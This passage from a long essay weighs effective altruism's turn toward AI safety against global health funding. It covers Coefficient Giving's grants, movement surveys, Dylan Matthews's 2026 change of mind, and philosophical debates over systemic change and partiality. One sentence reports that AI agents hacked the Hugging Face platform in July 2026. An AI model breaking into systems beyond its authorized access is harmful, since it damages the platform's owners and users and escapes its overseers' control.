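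Not all of the remaining money went to AI. Coefficient Giving also funds pandemic preparedness and campaigns to build more housing, and *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports more than $400 million in grants for people and farm animals. But Kaufman's argument doesn't cover such a funder. Moskovitz and Tuna had already pledged to give away most of their fortune, so the money they gave to AI safety was not money they would otherwise have spent on luxuries. Berger acknowledges that his organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions".

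GiveWell expects the programmes it funded with $427 million in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives. At the same average rate, the $157 million for technical AI safety would have saved roughly 32,000 more. The true loss was probably smaller, because extra money achieves less per dollar than the average, GiveWell already had $413 million at the start of the year, and Coefficient Giving might have spent the $157 million on chicken welfare or housing instead.

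In December 2025 the funder planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, which GiveWell (2025) reported would be a little over 10 per cent of the funder's giving. In July 2026 the funder changed course and raised the figure to $1 billion. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it was on track to give away $2 billion in the year, so GiveWell's share would be about half if the whole commitment counts towards that total. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell predicts that its own grants will approach or pass $1 billion in the year.

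Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a "one-off surge". Coefficient Giving's main reason is that it expects much more money for global health in future, from Good Ventures and others, and wants to use the cheap opportunities now and help charities grow in time to absorb that money. A secondary reason is that if transformative AI arrives soon and goes well, the world may become so much richer that aid is less needed later, so a fund meant for the poor should spend faster today. A belief about AI therefore helped move money towards poverty, a possibility neither Matthews nor Srinivasan had considered.

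The record for the movement as a whole is patchier. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco compiled grants by cause and at first concluded that AI was squeezing global health, but withdrew some of the conclusions after adding missing data. The fuller data showed GiveWell holding steady while total funding grew, so global health's share was shrinking even though the amount it received was not. A commenter calculated that between 2022 and 2024, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had removed a major donor, funding fell by 9 per cent for global health and by 13 per cent for long-term causes. The latest estimate, in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, is that global health receives about half of the money and catastrophic risks about 30 per cent, up from 20 per cent in 2024.

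### People and careers

Opinion within the movement shifted before the money did. In *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists results and analysis*, 37 per cent of the 2,352 effective altruists who answered named poverty as the top priority. Poverty was still the most popular single cause in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*. A year later, in Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 40.8 per cent of respondents chose the long-term future when made to choose one broad cause, more than chose any other. By 2022 poverty and AI risk had the highest ratings, according to *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, and in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* animal welfare joined the leading group for the first time.

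The questions changed from year to year and the respondents were volunteers, so subtracting one year's percentage from another's does not reliably measure change. Still, poverty clearly lost its lead, though it remained popular. The 2018 survey is more awkward for defenders of the big tent, because it found that more involved respondents tended to favour AI more and poverty less. Carey's commenter would have expected this if organisations were steering recruits, but it would also happen if people who studied the arguments found them convincing, or if those who cared most about poverty drifted away.

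Displacement is hardest to deny in careers. 80,000 Hours, which had once encouraged graduates to take banking jobs to fund bed nets, turned further towards AI in 2025. New donors can increase total funding, but an adviser who spends an hour on AI jobs can't spend that hour on poverty, and a graduate has one career at a time. Nobody seems to have counted the people who would otherwise have gone into global health. A former Giving What We Can researcher who had opposed the change wrote in 2026 that the speed of AI progress had shown the opposition to be largely mistaken.

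### Matthews's change of mind

Matthews gradually became less critical. He had helped to found Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism, and in 2022 he wrote there that the movement had changed his life for the better. He still worried about its turn towards the far future and its dependence on a few very rich donors.

In April 2026 Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He now thought he should not have dismissed the possibility that AI would improve quickly and change society, and that preparing for this could be among the most important things a person did. He clarified that he did not mean he should have adopted the AI people's exact views, since they disagreed among themselves. As evidence he named three people he met at the conference. Chris Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations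 inside neural networks, and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, founded the safety group Redwood Research.

These careers are impressive, but he lists the ones he remembers and says he has forgotten other names. A fair test of the 2015 bet would also include the attendees whose work achieved nothing.

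He blames two habits of thought. The first was trust in mainstream institutions. He had reasoned that if AI were such a big deal, universities, banks and insurers would be reacting, and they weren't. He now thinks they are worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it; even most computer scientists failed to foresee how far deep learning would go. The second was distrust of anything that sounded like futurism. He thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist" who could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but he felt that a machine that could outwit people required too many leaps of imagination.

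He has replaced these habits with greater trust in the people who predicted all this. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, when the actual figure was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion. Someone can be good at forecasting investment and the pace of progress and still be wrong about the chance of extinction or about what reduces it. Matthews still doubts predictions that the economy will grow by 30 per cent a year, and still thinks speculation of this sort is risky.

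Matthews's retraction does not mention much of his 2015 article. He recalls his fear that AI would distract the movement from the poor, but does not ask whether poverty work lost money or people. He also does not take back his example of the wizard and the $10 spell, or defend the argument from 10^52 future lives. He retracts only his dismissal of the technology, which does not settle whether his other complaints were right.

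Matthews also discloses that he now works for Coefficient Giving, on its fund for abundance and economic growth. He thanks Claire Zabel, who leads its preparations for AI arriving soon, among others for comments. A reader as suspicious of him as he was of AI risk's supporters in 2015 would discount the essay. As with the computer scientists, his interest is a reason to check his evidence rather than to assume he is wrong.

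### Whether being right about AI helped anyone

Readers discussing the essay on the movement's forum soon noticed that the movement could have correctly predicted AI's importance without making AI safer. One sceptic fully accepted the prediction but doubted that the movement had improved safety. AI companies would have studied how their models work internally anyway, the sceptic argued, because customers dislike black boxes, and Askell's work on Claude might have made it only superficially pleasant. In that case, the movement might have done more good by sticking to bed nets and hen welfare.

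Defenders pointed to government safety institutes, independent testing groups and training programmes that the movement had helped to staff. Berger gave the best single example. When AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood to get started and had granted it $36 million in November 2025, and Berger told Smith that this sort of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". As its funder, Berger has an interest in believing this, but the claim is plausible and more specific than anything Carey could offer in 2015. The example shows that philanthropy built something people now use, though it is still unknown how far the work has lowered the risk.

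A harsher objection is that early safety advocates helped start the AI race. They may have introduced DeepMind's founders to one another, encouraged the founding of OpenAI and given future company leaders their obsession with superintelligence. The forum member who raised this objection had not investigated the history and offered it only as a plausible way the whole effort could have done net harm. Even if it is true, safety work could still be worth funding now because the companies already exist.

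The AI boom may, however, pay for a great deal of poverty relief. Another participant noted that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and put the total at about $37.8 billion, more than five times what Coefficient Giving has ever given away. Many of the co-founders and their early employees came from effective altruism or related movements, and some had promised money to charity before AI was their main concern. If concern about AI risk led them to found the company, it will have brought in far more money than it diverted. But the race would then have the same origin as the donations, so anyone who credits the early advocates with the donations also has to count the race against them. The money has also not yet arrived, and Coefficient Giving warns that much of the new funding it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may never come.

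## Whether effective altruism can deal with politics and personal ties

Matthews wants effective altruists to go back to bed nets, but Srinivasan doubts that bed nets are enough. Most of her review would apply even if the movement had never taken up AI risk, because it concerns how effective altruists think about politics and about the people they know.

### Putting a price on politics

In one of MacAskill's examples, an Oxford student of philosophy, politics and economics wonders whether to go into electoral politics. Historically, about one in thirty politically ambitious students on that course has become a Member of Parliament. MacAskill combines those odds with a cautious estimate of the resources an average MP controls, and values her candidacy at £8 million. (If the whole sum comes from the chance of winning a seat, a seat is worth about £240 million.) The £8 million compares well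 enough with the value of her other possible careers to justify going into politics.

Srinivasan then asks how much good an anti-capitalist revolutionary would do. She grants that no principle of effective altruism rules revolution out. A supporter could even earn to give for it, as Engels did when he worked at a Manchester mill so that Marx could write. But to answer her question, somebody would have to put a value and a probability on an unrecognisably different world, perhaps with unrecognisably different people in it. She therefore thinks calculation helps least with the most important political questions. As the figures become less certain, people fall back on common sense, which is enough to tell that American prisons need fixing.

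A sympathetic member of the movement replied on its forum that people can compare political change with their other options by its expected value, V × P, where V is the value of the changed system and P is the probability that one person's efforts bring it about. MacAskill's financier, for example, saves about 580 lives over a career. If a revolution would save ten million lives on balance, a career spent on it does as much good if it raises the chance of success by about 1 in 17,000. People still have to argue about the values of V and P, and in the case of revolution they disagree even about whether V is positive.

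The same member found four possible objections in her review:

- Effective altruists never notice how valuable a changed system would be, because they think only about what individuals can do.
- They avoid the question because V × P is hard to estimate, and settle for options that leave politics alone.
- Changing the system is right for reasons other than its consequences.
- Changing the system is a poor choice for each person acting alone, but the best choice if enough people coordinate.

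The member rejected the charge of avoiding hard estimates, since people who fund work on existential risk plainly don't mind long odds. The member found the coordination problem the most worrying. At first the member agreed with a commenter that the review called for few concrete changes, but later took this back because coordination needed more thought.

### Institutions and individuals

Srinivasan calls effective altruism "a conservative movement". She complains that MacAskill does not address debt, imperialism, the exploitation of labour or the other deep sources of misery, and that the movement tries to understand power only "to better align itself with it". Philosophers argued about this institutional critique for several years.

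Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, answered this critique with a dilemma. If one person's efforts would help to bring about a good reform, they may well be the most good that person can do, since reforms to trade or finance affect millions of people. In that case, effective altruism already recommends them. If the efforts would achieve nothing because too few other people support the reform, it is hard to believe that the person should still spend money on the campaign when the same money could cure people of blindness. The critique is therefore either compatible with effective altruism or implausible. Berkey allows that effective altruists might be right to make reform their main work. But he points out that reform is slow and would mostly help people other than those who are poor today, so critics can't say that respect for today's poor requires it.

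The Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, had already defended the movement's focus on individuals. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes, and he can decide only what he will do. Srinivasan had complained that effective altruists treat the rest of the world as given. McMahan thinks they are right to, because each of us has to decide what to do given what others will in fact do. He argues that some people can relieve poverty directly while others campaign, and he compares condemning the first group to condemning a doctor for treating the victims of a war rather than abolishing its causes. He also worries that readers who are told that poverty is a problem for classes and states to solve will happily leave it to them.

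The comparison with the doctor works only if the treatment doesn't prolong the war. McMahan takes that possibility seriously and finds some of the economists' criticisms "quite forceful". Charities can undermine the work of governments and keep discontent low enough for a dictator to stay in power. Aid can also free a dictator's own money for weapons. If bed nets have such effects, the estimate of $3,400 per life leaves out a harm. An effective altruist can accept this argument without giving up any principle, which makes it harder to dismiss than a general complaint about capitalism.

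Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, tries to escape Berkey's dilemma. He imagines two donors who each choose between GiveDirectly and a group lobbying to remove immigration restrictions. A gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The lobbying succeeds only if both donors support it, in which case it lifts millions out of poverty.

| | Second donor chooses GiveDirectly | Second donor chooses the lobby |
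|---|---|---|
| **First donor chooses GiveDirectly** | 2 people leave poverty | 1 person leaves poverty |
| **First donor chooses the lobby** | 1 person leaves poverty | Millions leave poverty |

If both choose GiveDirectly, each does the most good possible given the other's choice, since switching alone would leave one more person poor. Both have followed effective altruism's advice, yet together they have missed the chance to help millions. Dietz concludes that the group has an obligation of its own to do the most good it can. He accepts what effective altruism tells individuals to do, so he avoids both sides of the dilemma, and he calls the theory incomplete rather than mistaken. He suggests that donors use "team reasoning", in which each donor works out which combination of actions would be best, then does their part if they expect the others to do theirs. Collins (2019) similarly argues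 in *Beyond individualism* that individuals have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate. MacAskill told a conference in 2017 that members should start asking how "we", and not just "I", can do the most good.

Antonin Broi (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, doubts that real donors get stuck in this way. They can talk to each other, and even a donor who cares only about her own impact has a good reason to do so. Team reasoning also makes sense only when you expect the other donor to join in, and then ordinary individual reasoning tells you to fund the lobby too. This seems right for two donors who trust each other, but it is less reassuring for thousands who disagree about politics. As Broi notes, though, a theory of collective obligation wouldn't make them agree either.

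Broi's own version of the critique targets the movement's methods. Effective altruists usually assume diminishing returns, where the first money spent on a problem does the most good, so they look for the easiest gains. Suppose, adapting his example, that one donation to a health charity does 0.6 units of good and a second adds 0.4, while a political campaign achieves nothing with one donation and 2 units with two. A donor who funds whatever does the most good next will choose the charity (0.6 against 0), and so will the next donor (0.4 against 0). Together they do 1 unit of good, when funding the campaign would have done 2. To achieve that, they would have had to pool or save their money before spending any.

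Pursuing the easiest improvements can also make the rest harder to achieve. When a charity provides a service that the government should provide, the people best able to lobby for a better public service may take their complaints to the charity instead.

Broi admits that it is difficult to name a campaign that definitely works like his example. A law either passes or fails, so some donation must be decisive, but nobody knows in advance which. If passing the law takes between 1 and 100 donations, and every number is equally likely, each donation has a 1 per cent chance of being decisive and the usual marginal reasoning works. His argument shows that the movement could overlook a good campaign, but not that it has done so.

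Timothy Syme, a philosopher who writes as a socialist, argued in 2019 that effective altruists ignore relevant evidence. Anyone who says that charity does the most good relies on some theory of why people are poor and how societies change, he said, and effective altruists hadn't examined theirs. He recommended the academic study of social movements. A reader on the movement's forum who had never heard of the field asked for two exemplary papers, and Syme suggested, slightly facetiously, the first volume of Marx's *Capital* and a book by Lenin. Another reader objected that human welfare had risen more since 1950 than in all earlier history, and put the chance that socialism would have done better at less than 1 per cent. Syme was happy to argue about economic history because he wanted effective altruists to see that they couldn't avoid it. But economic history may favour capitalism, so his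 point about evidence doesn't particularly support revolution.

The institutional critique still has supporters. The philosopher Alice Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, renewed the attack on the movement, and Brian Leiter, in Leiter Reports' *Against Effective Altruism* (2021), thought this critique was her "really decisive" point. That seems too strong. Berkey's dilemma is a good answer to anyone who thinks the principle of doing the most good excludes reform. It doesn't settle whether the people applying the principle have overlooked reforms worth funding, which depends on evidence about particular reforms.

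Effective altruists have gone into politics. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement as the first big funder of the American campaign for more housing. In 2022 the movement also backed a candidate for Congress in Oregon, Carrick Flynn, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. A political committee set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent $11 million supporting him, but he lost. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), Flynn had voted in only two of the past 30 elections, and one constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". The same article calls the movement "a conservative project", much as Srinivasan had, because it concentrates decisions among a few technocrats. Effective altruists no longer leave institutions alone, and may never have done so, but Srinivasan's remark about aligning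 with power fits the Flynn campaign fairly well.

### Too demanding or too trivial

Srinivasan sees a much harsher philosophy behind MacAskill's cheerful advice. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer compared a person who buys luxuries instead of giving to the poor with one who lets a child drown to keep his clothes clean. Taken seriously, the comparison may rule out a second pair of shoes or a drink at the pub. MacAskill says that effective altruists are committed to doing the most good possible, but he also allows a "cushy lifestyle" to people who give a lot. If they must do the most good, nearly everyone has to overhaul their life, but if they only have to make things better, every decent person already agrees, and it is hard to see what is new about effective altruism. Scharpf (2026) repeats the charge of unoriginality in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*,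 telling effective altruists that they "didn't invent cost-effective philanthropy".

The reply on the forum was that effective altruism asks people to do the most good they can with a significant share of their resources, in practice at least 10 per cent. This position is coherent and not trivial. A person who gives a tenth of her income to a guide-dog charity in honour of a blind relative is decent by any ordinary standard, but MacAskill thinks she has chosen wrongly. Training one dog and its owner costs £32,400, which by his estimate would save around fifteen lives if spent on bed nets. Berkey notes that Srinivasan appears to think this gift is permissible. If so, she can't also say that everyone accepts what effective altruists believe about giving.

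Her question about where the demand stops is harder to answer. If a child's life matters more than the first tenth of someone's income, it presumably matters more than the next hundredth too. The figure of ten per cent is borrowed from the tithe, and the reply gives no moral reason for stopping there. MacAskill's later description of effective altruism as a project avoids the difficulty, since members of a project can decide how much of their lives to give it. But the woman with the guide dog could then say that she never joined the project and so isn't bound by it.

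### The bereaved friend and the fistula hospital

Srinivasan is more concerned that utilitarianism demands the wrong things. Suppose you can spend a few hours consoling a bereaved friend or earning money for an effective charity. A utilitarian calculation favours the charity. The defender on the forum doubted that effective altruists would have to agree, since they don't aim to devote themselves entirely to helping others. Srinivasan had anticipated this answer and objected that it lets you stay with your friend because you have done enough good elsewhere, when the real reason to stay is that it is your friend who is in distress.

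The objection comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued in 1973 that utilitarianism alienates people from their own lives. Under utilitarianism, their projects and attachments count no more than anybody else's, so they must be ready to drop whatever they care about if that would do more good overall. Williams later described a man who can rescue only one of two people in equal danger and chooses his wife. If the man also has to reflect that morality permits this, Williams wrote, he has had "one thought too many". Srinivasan's friend is owed a similarly direct response.

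Srinivasan criticizes MacAskill's account of his visit to the Hamlin Fistula Hospital in Addis Ababa, which treats women injured in childbirth. He hugged patients and they thanked him, but he decided against donating to the Fistula Foundation because he could do more good elsewhere. He writes that a gift would have been unfair to the people he could have helped more, and that it was "arbitrary" that he had seen this problem up close rather than another. Srinivasan replies that it is equally arbitrary which family and friends we have. She argues that chance meetings can come to matter morally once they are part of a life, and suggests that even a fleeting hug might be enough. She also asks whether it isn't just as unfair that these women have a condition that is too expensive to treat to be worth funding.

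McMahan replies that effective altruism doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Singer started from an intuition about a drowning child that most people share, so a critic who refutes utilitarianism still has to explain what is wrong with Singer's argument. McMahan also argues that the appeal to one's own life would excuse too much. If my own projects excuse me from saving a stranger, they should also excuse me from the duty not to kill the stranger when killing matters as much to those projects.

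A reader commenting on a copy of McMahan's essay on the movement's forum objected that McMahan had mistaken the position he attacks for a request to be excused from morality. The reader said that, on this position, concern for friends is part of morality, as are reasons not to kill strangers and some reasons to help them. The reader is right about Srinivasan, who says explicitly that you should stay with your friend, not merely that you may. McMahan's argument about killing therefore doesn't apply to her view, but his point about Singer does, because anyone who counts friendship as part of morality still has to explain how much we owe to drowning children.

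The hospital is also a much weaker case for partiality than the friend. Friends share a history and rely on each other, while MacAskill's donation would go to strangers whichever charity he chose. If a hug is enough to redirect donations, patients at hospitals that rich people visit will do better than patients elsewhere. Srinivasan's politics also requires some of the impartiality she distrusts. A union organiser running a strike may have to leave a grieving friend too, and anyone who asks the rich to care about distant workers is asking them to look beyond the people they happen to have met.

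### Revolution and AI as long shots

Srinivasan criticizes effective altruists both for keeping to what they can measure and for backing AI work whose effects nobody can measure. These complaints are consistent. If people can choose their own numbers when they assess anything other than controlled interventions such as bed nets, we should expect a movement popular in Silicon Valley to give the benefit of the doubt to AI work but not to revolution.

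But then she can't hold the lack of good numbers against AI work alone. Berkey raises the problem in a footnote. He argues that supporters of work on existential risk accept low odds of an enormous benefit, so they should also be open to political long shots. Critics who would put institutional reform ahead of both bed nets and existential risk also need a principle to justify that ranking, and he doubts that they have one.

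The comparison also raises a problem for effective altruists. Since they have accepted rough guesses about AI, they can't dismiss revolution because its odds are guesswork. They also can't say that the potential benefit is too small. Anyone who counts the vast number of future lives has reason to care what institutions those people will live under, and a lasting improvement could benefit all of them.

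They can still argue that V × P is lower. Only a handful of organisations worked on AI risk in 2015, whereas socialists had been organising for well over a century, so one more revolutionary would probably add less than one more person working on AI risk. This assumes diminishing returns, which Broi questions. Nearly everyone also agrees that human extinction would be bad, while people disagree about whether life after a revolution would be better. Several past revolutions ended in mass killing, although work on AI can backfire too.

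These arguments are much weaker against modest reforms. Dietz cites the suggestion that changes to trade rules and financial regulation could lift millions of people out of poverty. Economists can estimate such benefits, and the odds that a lobbying campaign succeeds are no harder to estimate than the odds that a small research institute prevents extinction. The defender on the forum said that some effective altruists had considered trade, debt and nationalism and decided that other causes were more tractable or more neglected. The defender also said that naming a problem is a long way from knowing what to do about it. That is a reasonable answer to Srinivasan, but she was reviewing *Doing Good Better*, and the defender conceded that MacAskill hadn't made those comparisons in the book.
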